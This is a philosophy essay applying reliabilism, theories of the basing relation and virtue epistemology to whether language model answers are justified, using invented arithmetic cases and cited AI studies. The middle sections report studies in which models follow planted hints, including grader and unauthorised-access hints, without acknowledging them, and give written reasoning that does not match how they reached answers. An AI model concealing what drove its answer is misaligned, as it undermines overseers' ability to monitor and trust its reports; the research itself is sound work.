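The new evil demon problem challenges reliabilism's claim that justification requires reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces it to papers by Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer in 1983 and by Cohen alone in 1984. Imagine people whose experiences are exactly like ours, except that a demon causes them all and nothing they seem to see exists. Their perception is unreliable, so a simple reliabilist has to say that their beliefs about the world around them are unjustified. But they think about their experiences just as carefully as we do. *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* describes the intuition that they are justified in believing whatever we are justified in believing.

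Approved-list reliabilists can explain this intuition, because perception is on everybody's list of good processes. Others distinguish two senses of "reliable". The victims' perception is unreliable in their world but reliable in ours, so their beliefs are justified in one sense and unjustified in another. Some philosophers deny that the victims are justified. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that a person's evidence consists of what they know, so the victims have less evidence than we do. These philosophers usually grant that the victims' beliefs are good in some other way.

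The denial is easier to accept in the case of the traveller who trusted the stopped station clock. The traveller did nothing wrong, but someone who knew the clock had stopped would ignore it. These judgements are compatible because a person can handle evidence well even when its source is bad.

A reliabilist could also say that the traveller's belief came from reading a station clock, which is usually a reliable process. But it also came from reading this particular clock, which is unreliable.

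### Which process?

Choosing between such descriptions is known as the generality problem. Goldman raised it in 1979, and Conee and Feldman (1998) argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it defeats reliabilism. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes there is a maple near the house. The chain of events from the tree to the belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process can have one, and this chain belongs to countless types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. It is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, though here the obstruction is a window.

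Conee and Feldman say that reliabilists need a general rule for selecting the right type. The rule has to give believable verdicts without implicitly depending on another theory of justification, for instance by sorting beliefs into those with good evidence and those without. Choosing a type case by case isn't enough, and they compare it to saying that horses of "the suitable type" win races, then deciding which horses are suitable by looking at which ones won.

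Everyday descriptions don't give such a rule. A quick glance can justify believing that there's a tree in the garden but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves, so "a quick glance" is too broad. Scientific descriptions give too many answers, because the same event in Smith's brain is an electrochemical process, an organic process and a visual one. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

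But giving up reliabilism doesn't solve the problem. Any plausible theory has to allow that people can sometimes justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it in a reliable way. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a heart attack by applying a rule that the doctor knows is right 95% of the time. If the patient is a woman under 40 and the doctor is at the end of a night shift, the rule may have a different success rate for such patients or at such hours. An opponent of reliabilism who thinks the doctor's belief is justified has to explain why the 95% is the figure that matters. This argument applies only to people who rely on a known success rate, as many users of AI do.

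### 95%, 99% or 60%

In an invented example, a model gets 95% of 1,000 addition problems right. It gets 99% right on the 897 sums without a long row of carries, but only 60% on the 103 sums with one. That is about 9 mistakes in the first group and 41 in the second. Now the model correctly answers a sum with a long row of carries. Which figure should we use to judge whether this answer is justified?

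The 95% depends as much on the mix of sums in the test as on the model. If half of the sums had long carries, the same model would score 79.5%. Using the overall figure for every answer would also mean treating an answer to a hard sum as just as well justified as an answer to an easy one.

If we use a narrower type, 60% looks like the right figure, but it's hard to know where to stop narrowing. Perhaps the model gets 80% of long-carry sums right when both numbers are even. The narrowest type is this model answering this exact sum. If the model always chooses its top-scoring token, it will give the same answer every time, so its reliability is 100% if the answer is correct and 0% if it isn't. Justification would then be no different from truth, because every correct answer would be justified and every mistake unjustified.

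The purpose of the answer matters too. Wallis imagines a city dweller who can recognise red barns but is bad at recognising other barns. This person can know that a particular red building is a barn, but not how many barns they have passed in a day. Similarly, somebody who wants the answer to one easy sum can rely on the 99%. Somebody who needs every entry to be right in a table of 90 easy sums and 10 long carries has about one chance in 400 of getting that, if the errors are independent.

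### The range of cases for AI

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, asks a related question about people who believe what an AI system tells them, for instance that a photograph they can't see contains a dog. A good image classifier may be right more than 90% of the time on its test images. Over all possible images, though, practically every classifier is unreliable, because most possible images are meaningless static and many classifiers can't answer "I don't know".

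Restricting the range to realistic images doesn't solve this. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles. The classifier recognised them perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of the possible poses wrong. It mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Reliability can also change over time. Systems that predicted demand for products worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people bought far more hand gel and face masks.

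Buijsman thinks that people can still get justified beliefs from such systems, and concludes that reliability must be measured over a smaller range. Most proposed solutions to the generality problem don't describe the process narrowly enough to give this result, because they classify a process by what goes on in the believer's mind, and the user always just believes what the AI says. Another proposal divides processes by any factor that affects their success rate, but this can lead back to types that contain only true beliefs or only false ones. For example, someone who adds when they should multiply gets 2 × 2 right, so "adding to find 2 × 2" would count as a perfectly reliable process.

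Measuring reliability under normal circumstances doesn't work well either. Some systems that classified faces by gender were right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group they did worst on, even though all of these faces are normal. We can't use the training images to define what is normal, because the errors came partly from a training set that left people out.

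Buijsman proposes judging reliability by the cases in which both the input and the content of the belief are similar to those in the actual case. For a photograph of a white man, we look at how well the classifier does on faces similar to his, and for a photograph of a Black woman, on faces similar to hers. We also look at how often it is right about the particular thing it reports, since a system can be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising printers. The reliability must not be accidental, though Buijsman leaves open exactly what that means.

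In the adding example this gives 60%, if sums with long carries are the similar ones. But similarity raises the generality problem again on a smaller scale. The sums 1,999 + 1 and 1,998 + 1 are almost the same size, but the first needs three carries and the second needs none. To decide which sums are similar in the way that matters, we need some idea of what makes the model fail, which good tests or research into its mechanism can reveal. So knowing how a model reaches its answers can be useful even to a strict reliabilist, because it helps determine which success rate applies.

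### What heuristics can justify

Reliabilists don't object to combining heuristics as such. On Goldman's view, muddled thinking is bad because it often leads to error, and a set of heuristics that rarely does so isn't bad in that way. The individual heuristics don't have to be able to find the answer alone. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, the rough estimate and the last digit were each compatible with many wrong answers. If we treat these intermediate results as beliefs, Goldman's second rule applies, and both must be justified themselves. If we don't, the whole calculation is one process and only its combined success rate counts. Either way, the answer can be justified as long as the combined process is reliable over the relevant range.

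Whether the comma model counts as reliable depends on that range. It is perfectly reliable on quizzes by the author who left commas out of primes. But Buijsman's test seems to count against it, because writing 7,387 without a comma is a small, plausible change that reverses the answer. Buijsman distinguishes plausible changes from implausible ones using the example of young birds that recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak. The birds would fail if the spot were green, but parents don't have green spots, so this doesn't make the birds unreliable.

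A user who knows the model's track record is in a much better position than Norman. Goldman points out that if a kindly demon made wishes come true, people who learned from experience that wishful thinking worked would be justified in relying on it. BonJour's side can agree, since Hauptli notes that, for BonJour, an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. Computational reliabilists apply a similar idea to opaque algorithms. So internalists and externalists can both accept that a good record justifies believing a model's next answer, even if they disagree about whether the model's own answer is justified.

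The record supports only a limited conclusion, though. If a user has checked 1,000 answers to questions chosen randomly from one source and found no mistakes, the error rate on questions from that source is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce a perfect run less than 5% of the time. If only 20 of those questions were sums with long carries, the same reasoning shows only that the error rate on such sums is probably below about 14%. The record is evidence about questions from a different source only if there is some reason to think they are similar.

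A user who knows only that the adding model is right 95% of the time, and has no reason to think a sum is unusual, can reasonably be 95% confident in its answer. If the user then learns that the sum has a long carry and that the model gets only 60% of those right, their confidence should fall to 60%, even if the answer is correct.

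## Two jurors with the same evidence: is the answer based on its reasons?

A success rate shows how often a model is right, but not why it gave a particular answer. Many epistemologists think the reason matters in its own right, because they hold that a belief is well founded only if the believer holds it for good reasons.

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors at the murder trial of Mr Mansour, who is guilty. Miss Knowit and Miss Not have both followed the whole trial closely, so both have good reason to believe he did it. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, but Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Turri says that only Miss Knowit knows Mansour is guilty. Both jurors have propositional justification, since they have the same good reasons, but only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, because only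 her belief is based on those reasons.

The jurors agree about Mansour, but they may disagree about the next defendant. If that person looks suspicious and has a solid alibi, Miss Not will probably get the verdict wrong. A reliabilist would care about this difference too, because judging guilt by appearance presumably has a much worse record than weighing evidence.

A model can be in the same position as Miss Not. Suppose someone asks whether 7,387 is prime and mentions in the question that 83 times 89 is 7,387. The model has a proof that the answer is "no". If it answers "no" because of the comma, it has a good reason for its answer but isn't basing the answer on it.

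### Good reasons, badly used

Turri thinks a belief can be unjustified even if the believer has good reasons for it and bases it on them, though epistemologists have often assumed otherwise. In his example, Mr Ponens and Mr F. A. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these two facts alone that the Spurs will win. Ponens reasons in the normal way, while Lacy follows a rule Turri calls "modus profusus", which allows him to infer anything from any two premises. Lacy's premises prove his conclusion, and he believes it because of them, but his rule would also have let him conclude that the Spurs would lose.

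Another juror, Miss Improper, knows that Mansour had a motive and had threatened the victim, that witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. She concludes that he is guilty, but only because she has read in her tea leaves that these facts make his guilt very likely.

Turri compares such people to a carpenter who has the finest tools and timber but builds a bad deck. Reversing the usual order of explanation, he proposes that people have good reason to believe something because they have some competent way of coming to believe it. Applied to AI, this would mean that evidence in a prompt doesn't give a model good reasons if the model has no competent way of using it. Demircioglu (2019), in *The priority of propositional justification*, replies that Turri's cases are far from decisive. Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*,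 questions whether a justified belief has to be based on good reasons.

Whoever is right about the word "justified", Lacy's method should worry anyone who has to rely on him. Changing the premises easily exposes the problem. If the match against the Pistons is cancelled, Ponens will stop inferring that the Spurs will win, but Lacy's rule still lets him infer it. Users can test a model for the same problem by changing the evidence in the prompt and checking whether the conclusion changes as it should.

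### What makes something a person's reason

Causal accounts of basing hold that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief or keeps it in place. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri supports this by pointing out that reasons make a difference. Suppose you think a juror believes the defendant is guilty because of an eyewitness's testimony, but then learn that the testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, the juror holds that belief. You would conclude that the testimony wasn't the juror's reason.

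But a belief can have causes that aren't reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea on their leg and comes to believe that it hurts. Their belief that they saw Sylvia helped cause the belief about their leg, but it isn't their reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

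Kevin McCain excludes such chains by counting only direct causes as bases. Oddly, if Sally infers one thing from her evidence and then something else from that, her final belief isn't based on the evidence on his view, though he can still say that it depends on it. Turri instead requires that the reason cause the belief through one of the believer's habits of thought. Sylvan, in *Epistemic Reasons II*, objects with the case of a pessimist who has a settled habit of thinking "yet so much food is bad" whenever the thought "some food is good" comes up. The existence of good food isn't the pessimist's reason for believing that much food is bad.

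On a causal account, a model's answer is based on a reason only if the answer changes when researchers remove that reason. Deviant chains, in which the reason causes the answer in the wrong way, are possible here too. Suppose a question gives the number as 7387, without a comma, and the model writes "7,387 = 83 × 89" before answering "no". Researchers delete that line and the answer changes to "yes", so the line caused the "no". But if this is the comma model, it answered "no" because of the comma in that line, not the factors. To find this out, researchers would need to remove the comma and leave the factors.

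Keith Lehrer challenged causal accounts with the case of a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The evidence points to the client for the first seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, in which he has absolute faith, indicate it. He then finds a complicated but sound argument that the cards are right. He sees that the argument works, but it couldn't have convinced him on its own, because the murders are so horrible and he so wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. Only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge, but Goldman and Turri find this unconvincing.

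Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer with a counterfactual account. Roughly, a belief is also based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent and the person had still held the belief. The standard counterexample concerns a student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates how long each swing takes. Her belief about the time is based on her belief about the length. But if she had somehow held both beliefs without measuring, her belief about the time could have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply, wrongly, that her belief about the length is also based on her belief about the time.

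Under a counterfactual account, a model would get credit for a sound method that played no part in its answer but would have taken over if a shortcut had failed. Turri compares such a reason to a star baseball pitcher who sits out a game that his team wins. The team would also have won with him, but he made no difference to this win. A standby method is worth having if it would take over. The lawyer's argument would not have taken over, because if the cards had pointed to guilt, he would have believed his client guilty.

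Doxastic accounts hold that a belief is based on a reason if the believer thinks the reason supports it. The usual counterexample is Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells Ezekiel that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be strange if his belief that it is raining were then based on his belief in God. Small children are another problem for doxastic accounts, because children can believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

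A doxastic account would require a model to represent both the factors and the fact that having them rules out being prime. It would also rely heavily on the model's own view of its reasons. This is risky because Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school after using a different one to add 36 and 59.

On dispositional accounts, what a belief is based on depends on what would make the believer change their mind. Miss Knowit would reconsider if the fingerprints turned out to be someone else's, and Miss Not would reconsider if Mansour looked respectable. But people can have very strange dispositions. Gibbs (2019), in *Basing for the Bayesian*, considers someone who becomes more confident of certain things whenever their stomach hurts, and reports that people disagree about whether the stomach ache is then a basis. Sylvan would add that the believer has to treat something as a reason.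 This takes some competence at following a pattern of thought, even a bad one, but it doesn't take the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat something as prey without having the concept of prey.

This seems the most useful kind of account for AI because it doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own reasons and directly concerns what the model would do in other cases. To apply it, researchers can change the factors, the comma and the wording one at a time and see which changes affect the answer. Some philosophers would want more than this. *What the tortoise should do* (2024) argues that existing accounts of basing face a dilemma. If they describe a neutral process, they miss how a believer responds to what a reason means. If they add a principle that links the reason to the belief, they make basing too intellectual and risk a regress. The first problem matters more for crediting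 a model with reasons than for predicting its next answer.

### Can a sum of heuristics be a basis?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, a rough estimate and a rule about the last digit each supplied part of the answer. The answer can still be based on both, since Turri requires only that a reason be part of the cause. The last-digit rule also affects the model's output. When researchers altered the rule, the model's prediction of a journal's date changed.

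Larger collections of heuristics are harder to judge, because removing any one may change nothing. But the same is true of ordinary evidence. Suppose a juror would convict Mansour on any three of the four facts about the motive, the threat, the witnesses and the fingerprints. She knows all four, so she would still convict without any one of them. Her belief is nonetheless based on the four facts together, even though no single one is necessary. Turri admits he has no clear intuitions about whether each cause makes a difference when there are more causes than needed. With models, researchers can avoid this problem by switching off whole groups of heuristics, as they did with Llama 3.

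The basis can be larger still. Gibbs considers Bayesians, who think that a person's degrees of confidence in different things should all fit together. Nobody can check whether all of theirs do. A machine that read each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years to test whether 138 statements are consistent. Gibbs concludes that a person can base a belief on how it fits the rest without surveying them all, if they are disposed to revise it when it doesn't fit. Similarly, a model's answer can be based on its heuristics without the model having any overview of them, as long as the answer would change if enough of them supported a different one.

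When people see that something is square, they don't judge that their experience supports the belief. Sylvan holds that such a belief can still have a basis, because processes below the level of conscious thought connect the two. *The many ways of the basing relation* (Moretti and Piazza, 2019) likewise distinguishes beliefs that people form as an immediate response to an experience from beliefs that they infer from other beliefs. A model's immediate answer to 36 + 59 could have a basis in roughly the same way, even if, as a doxastic theorist might object, the model never judges that its heuristics support the answer.

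So a sum of heuristics can be a basis, but it may be a bad or mixed one. Turri suggests that basing might come in degrees, which fits the way models add up scores. If the comma adds 5 to the score for "no" and the sound rules about numbers add 1, the answer is based mostly on the comma, however good the rules are.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A model's written reasoning seems to show what its answer is based on, but it can be wrong, just as people often give plausible reasons for their choices that played no part in them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is a faithful explanation only if each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, and the reasoning includes every important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they admit that a model can honestly report a bad argument.

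The best-known figures on soundness come from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), which examined 10,734 step-by-step answers from three small models to maths problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Other AI models graded each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani classed the reasoning as flawed if the steps averaged below 0.8. By this standard, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. The highest figure was 84%, for Qwen on questions that require combining facts. Asking the models to criticise or verify their own reasoning usually made it worse.

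The cut-off makes these percentages hard to interpret. One wrong step can ruin a ten-step argument, but if the other nine are correct, the average is 0.9 and the reasoning passes. A four-step argument with two small slips averages 0.75 and fails. The graders' agreement was 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three models are small and, by late 2026, old, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the models that most people now use.

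A wrong step doesn't by itself show what the answer was based on. In Advani's example, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, and gets 12. That is the right answer, but 80 times 0.2 is 16. Either the model made two mistakes that cancelled out or, more plausibly, it got 12 in some way it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. They describe a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter.

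### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether written reasoning leaves out an important cause by planting one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. This is like asking Miss Not to explain her verdict and checking whether she mentions Mansour's looks.

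Chen and colleagues did this with two leading models of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

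These figures depend heavily on the method used to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a keyword search that passed unclear cases to three other AI judges. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found an acknowledgement. It leaves out a hint that only reordered the options.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
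|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The keyword search accepts any mention of what the professor believes, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. A model that writes "the professor favours B, but let me work it out" and then argues for B has mentioned the hint without stating that it decided the answer.

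Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its final answers. Someone who reads only the final answers would therefore miss most mentions of the hint.

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, and guessing their figures from the trend would be unwise. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests this is partly because the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous and the model may have been updated.

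### Changing the reasoning or cutting it short

A hint test can show that the reasoning leaves something out, but not whether the answer depended on the rest of it. To test that, researchers change the reasoning itself. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning by nine models and altered it at one of five points. The changes included inserting a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered text. In most conditions it still reached the right answer nearly always, though early changes reduced accuracy more and small models recovered less well.

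The answers may still have depended on the reasoning, because the models kept writing after the change and could notice and repair the damage. They often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" before doing so, and some changes made the reasoning more than three times as long. Accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning in a way that removed these expressions of doubt but kept the content the same. Recovering may also have been fairly easy, since all nine models had already solved these problems.

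In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence, made them answer immediately and measured their confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence rather than rising gradually, and after that sentence the model nearly always gave the answer it would have given at the end. Google's gemma-4-26B reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

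They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the second test the model could still read its intact earlier work. The later reasoning had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers, but the answers clearly depended mostly on the earlier reasoning.

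A model's internal activity also carries signs of when its answer settles. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that reads this activity, to detect that point. On one set of maths problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b located it to within two sentences in 92% of cases. Stopping the model there cut the reasoning by about a third with little loss of accuracy. Boppana and colleagues found that a model's activity can reveal its final answer before its text does, and that this happens less on harder problems.

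A juror who makes up her mind halfway through a trial may spend the rest of it nodding at the prosecutor, but her verdict is still based on what she heard in the first half. Similarly, a model's answer can be based on the first half of its reasoning even if the second half is mostly for show.

### Incomplete or idle?

Researchers disagree about how worrying these results are. Barez and colleagues think many researchers trust written reasoning too much. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of what a model was actually doing. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. Barez and colleagues recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as an explanation without further tests.

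Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests can make models look worse than they are. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this warning but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish incomplete reasoning from idle reasoning, which has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model works through a chemistry question and correctly rules out A and D, but can't decide between B and C until a hint about the professor tips it towards B. If it never mentions the professor, its reasoning is incomplete, and a hint test will count it as unfaithful. But the reasoning still ruled out two of the four answers. A juror who was swayed by both the fingerprints and Mansour's looks,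 but mentions only the fingerprints, is in the same position.

On hard problems, a model's answer often depends on the steps it writes. Scalena and colleagues studied only cases where the model couldn't answer correctly without reasoning, or was much less confident without it, and found that the early steps clearly mattered. Because they left out the easier cases, their results don't show how often models write reasoning they don't need. This is probably common on easy questions, which a model can answer at once.

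The two faults call for different checks. If the reasoning is idle, reading it more carefully won't help, because its errors needn't affect the answer and a flawless argument is no reason to trust the answer. If the reasoning is real but incomplete, checking it can expose mistakes, but the reader also has to look for influences the model might not mention, such as a remark in the prompt about which answer the user prefers.

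### Do model outputs lack a basis?

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* makes the stronger claim that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. The claim rests on two experiments in which a model had to choose an action and explain why it would work. In one, the model chose settings to make computer programs run faster. Its actions helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In the other, the model adjusted the training of a neural network. Its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its actions helped only 60% of the time.

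These results are good evidence against judging an action by how sensible its explanation sounds. In the first experiment, at least 31% of all the actions must have worked despite a wrong explanation. For example, the model recommended a change to reduce how often a program failed to find data in fast memory. The program got slightly faster, but the number of these failures stayed the same.

But an action can be based on a false reason. A sailor who steers by the sun, believing that it circles the earth, may reach the harbour because of that belief. Miss Not's verdict also had a basis, though it wasn't the evidence. To show that the model's actions weren't based on its explanations, one would have to show that it would have acted the same way with a different explanation, and a difference between two success rates can't establish that.

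The second experiment has the opposite problem. A doctor can prescribe a drug because of a correct diagnosis and find that it doesn't work. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed that a spike in the size of the updates had made training unstable. It then limited their size, which is a standard remedy, but the network's error got worse. Even so, the model seems to have chosen the remedy because of its diagnosis.

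The argument also changes the meaning of "basing." Epistemologists use the word for the link between a belief and its reasons, while *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* calls for correct actions to follow from correct explanations. That is a reasonable standard for an AI system, but it combines basing with having true reasons and choosing well.

More direct experiments count against the general claim. When researchers swapped Texas for another state inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, it named a different capital. When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the early reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, many of its answers changed too. On a causal or dispositional account, these answers were based on the earlier steps. A model may therefore resemble Miss Knowit on one question and Miss Not on the next, so whether its answer is based on good reasons has to be settled case by case.

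## The archer: does success come from competence?

Even someone who reasons well from good evidence can reach the truth by luck. Virtue epistemologists try to exclude these cases by asking whether the success came from the person's ability.

In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) explains the idea with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer shoots an arrow that would hit the bull's-eye in normal conditions. A gust of wind blows it off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it would have missed without the second gust.

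Sosa assesses beliefs in the same way. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief.

This is meant to answer a question from Plato's *Meno*. A traveller with a true belief about where Larissa is will get there just as surely as one who knows, so why is knowledge better? Sosa answers that success through skill is a better performance than success through luck. But a good performance can have very little value, like an excellent shot at a circle drawn in the sand for no reason. A traveller who only wants to reach Larissa today can do without knowledge, but aptness matters more if he will need directions from the same source again tomorrow.

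### Applying the terms to a model

These terms can apply to an AI model whether or not it is an agent. Sosa says that bridges, hearts and thermostats can perform well or badly, and that a thermostat has an aim even though the aim doesn't motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* quotes Sosa's definition of a competence as a disposition with a basis in the performer that would ensure success, or make it highly likely, in appropriately normal conditions.

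All four models' answer of "no" about 7,387 was accurate. The factoring model's answer was also apt, because the model got it right by using a method that reliably settles such questions. The random model showed no skill. The model that added up rough rules showed some, but it is right only about six times in ten about numbers that pass its checks, which falls short of "highly likely".

Errors in reasoning can cancel out as the two gusts did. In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) describes Isabella, who spends three days on a long mathematical proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign after the first day and adds one elsewhere after the second. The changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. The model that found 15% of 80 despite a wrong written step may have been lucky in a similar way. If it instead corrected its mistake without writing the correction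 down, its answer could be apt.

A lucky success isn't always a reason for distrust. The archer in the wind is still a good archer, so betting on the next arrow would be sensible, while betting on a poor tennis player after one superb serve would be foolish. An apt success doesn't guarantee another either, because Sosa allows a competence to be fragile. An archer who narrowly escaped being drugged before a contest can still make an apt shot. Language models can be fragile too, as Llama 3 8B was when it had to multiply in word problems instead of Python code.

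Some philosophers think knowledge doesn't require reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Turri's argument that no other achievement requires it, so knowledge doesn't either. A baseball batter who gets a hit three times in ten can still get each one through skill. In experiments on beliefs from perception and memory, about 80% of people said that someone knew something, whether that person was right 90% of the time or only 10%. If Turri is right, a model's correct answer could count as knowledge even if the model is too unreliable to trust.

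### Choosing which shots to take

An archer in a competition has to shoot when their turn comes, but a hunter can choose which shots to take. Sosa therefore assesses whether a shot was well selected, and calls it "meta-apt" if it was. Suppose a hunter who has been drinking shoots in stormy weather. If the hunter happens to be just sober enough and the wind happens to drop, the shot can still hit the target through skill. It is then apt but not meta-apt, because taking it was reckless. A hunter can also choose badly by being too timid to take an easy shot.

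A model can say it doesn't know instead of answering. If the invented addition model declined every sum with a long row of carries, it would give up about 62 correct answers to avoid 41 wrong ones, and it would be right about 99% of the time on the rest. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Ability or character

Virtue epistemologists disagree about what an intellectual virtue is. Virtue reliabilists such as Sosa and John Greco count any stable ability that leads to the truth, including good eyesight or memory. Virtue responsibilists such as Linda Zagzebski count character traits that a person has cultivated, such as open-mindedness and conscientiousness.

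Zagzebski argues that reliability alone can't explain why knowledge is better than true belief, since a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. *Intellectual Virtue*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Zagzebski thinks the extra value can come from the believer's motive, a love of truth. A reliabilist can easily credit a model with a virtue, but Zagzebski could do so only if the model cared about the truth.

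A good cup of coffee may be no better for having come from a good machine, but anyone who wants another cup tomorrow should care about the machine. Someone who will use a model again should likewise care how it reached a correct answer.

The habits that responsibilists admire are still useful in a model without motives. Developers can train it to recheck its steps or look for evidence against its first answer. Jason Kawall adds that philosophers have neglected virtues that help other people know things, such as honesty and a willingness to explain one's reasons. A model that follows a hint about a professor's opinion without mentioning it lacks something like these virtues, even when the hint is correct.

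### The stranger in Chicago

A person who believes a model's answer often contributes very little to its being right. Lackey argues that this is a general problem for virtue epistemology. In Lackey's example, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby, a lifelong resident, correctly tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her at once. Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is. But he deserves little credit for being right, because the passerby's knowledge of Chicago explains his success.

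Wayne Riggs replies that Morris may not know that the tower is two blocks east, since it would be improper for him simply to assert it if someone else asked him the way soon afterwards. Lackey thinks this reply would rule out too much ordinary knowledge. When the woman in the next seat on a plane says her name is Amanda, most people couldn't tell if she were lying, but they can still learn her name from her.

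Greco and Sosa prefer to give Morris part of the credit. Sosa compares him to a quarterback whose pass leads to a touchdown, a success that belongs partly to the quarterback and more fully to the team. Lackey answers that Morris is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw the ball to the other team or into the crowd, but doesn't know that the player who catches it is well placed.

Lackey also argues that if partial credit is enough for knowledge, people who are right by luck will count as knowing too. Suppose Nolan sees what look like two sheep and concludes that there are two sheep in the field. One is a goat dressed as a sheep, but a second real sheep is hidden behind a rock. Nolan's eyesight deserves part of the credit for his true belief, yet he doesn't know that there are two sheep.

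This is a serious problem for the claim that people must earn their knowledge, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to follow the directions. For that purpose, somebody's competence has to explain why the directions are right, but it needn't be Morris's. Greco later moved toward this view by treating knowledge from testimony as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer.

A hearer can choose a source more carefully than Morris did. Lackey accepts that someone who investigates the leading historians of the Second World War and picks the best one to consult may deserve some credit for what they learn. A user who tests several models on relevant questions before choosing one is in a similar position.

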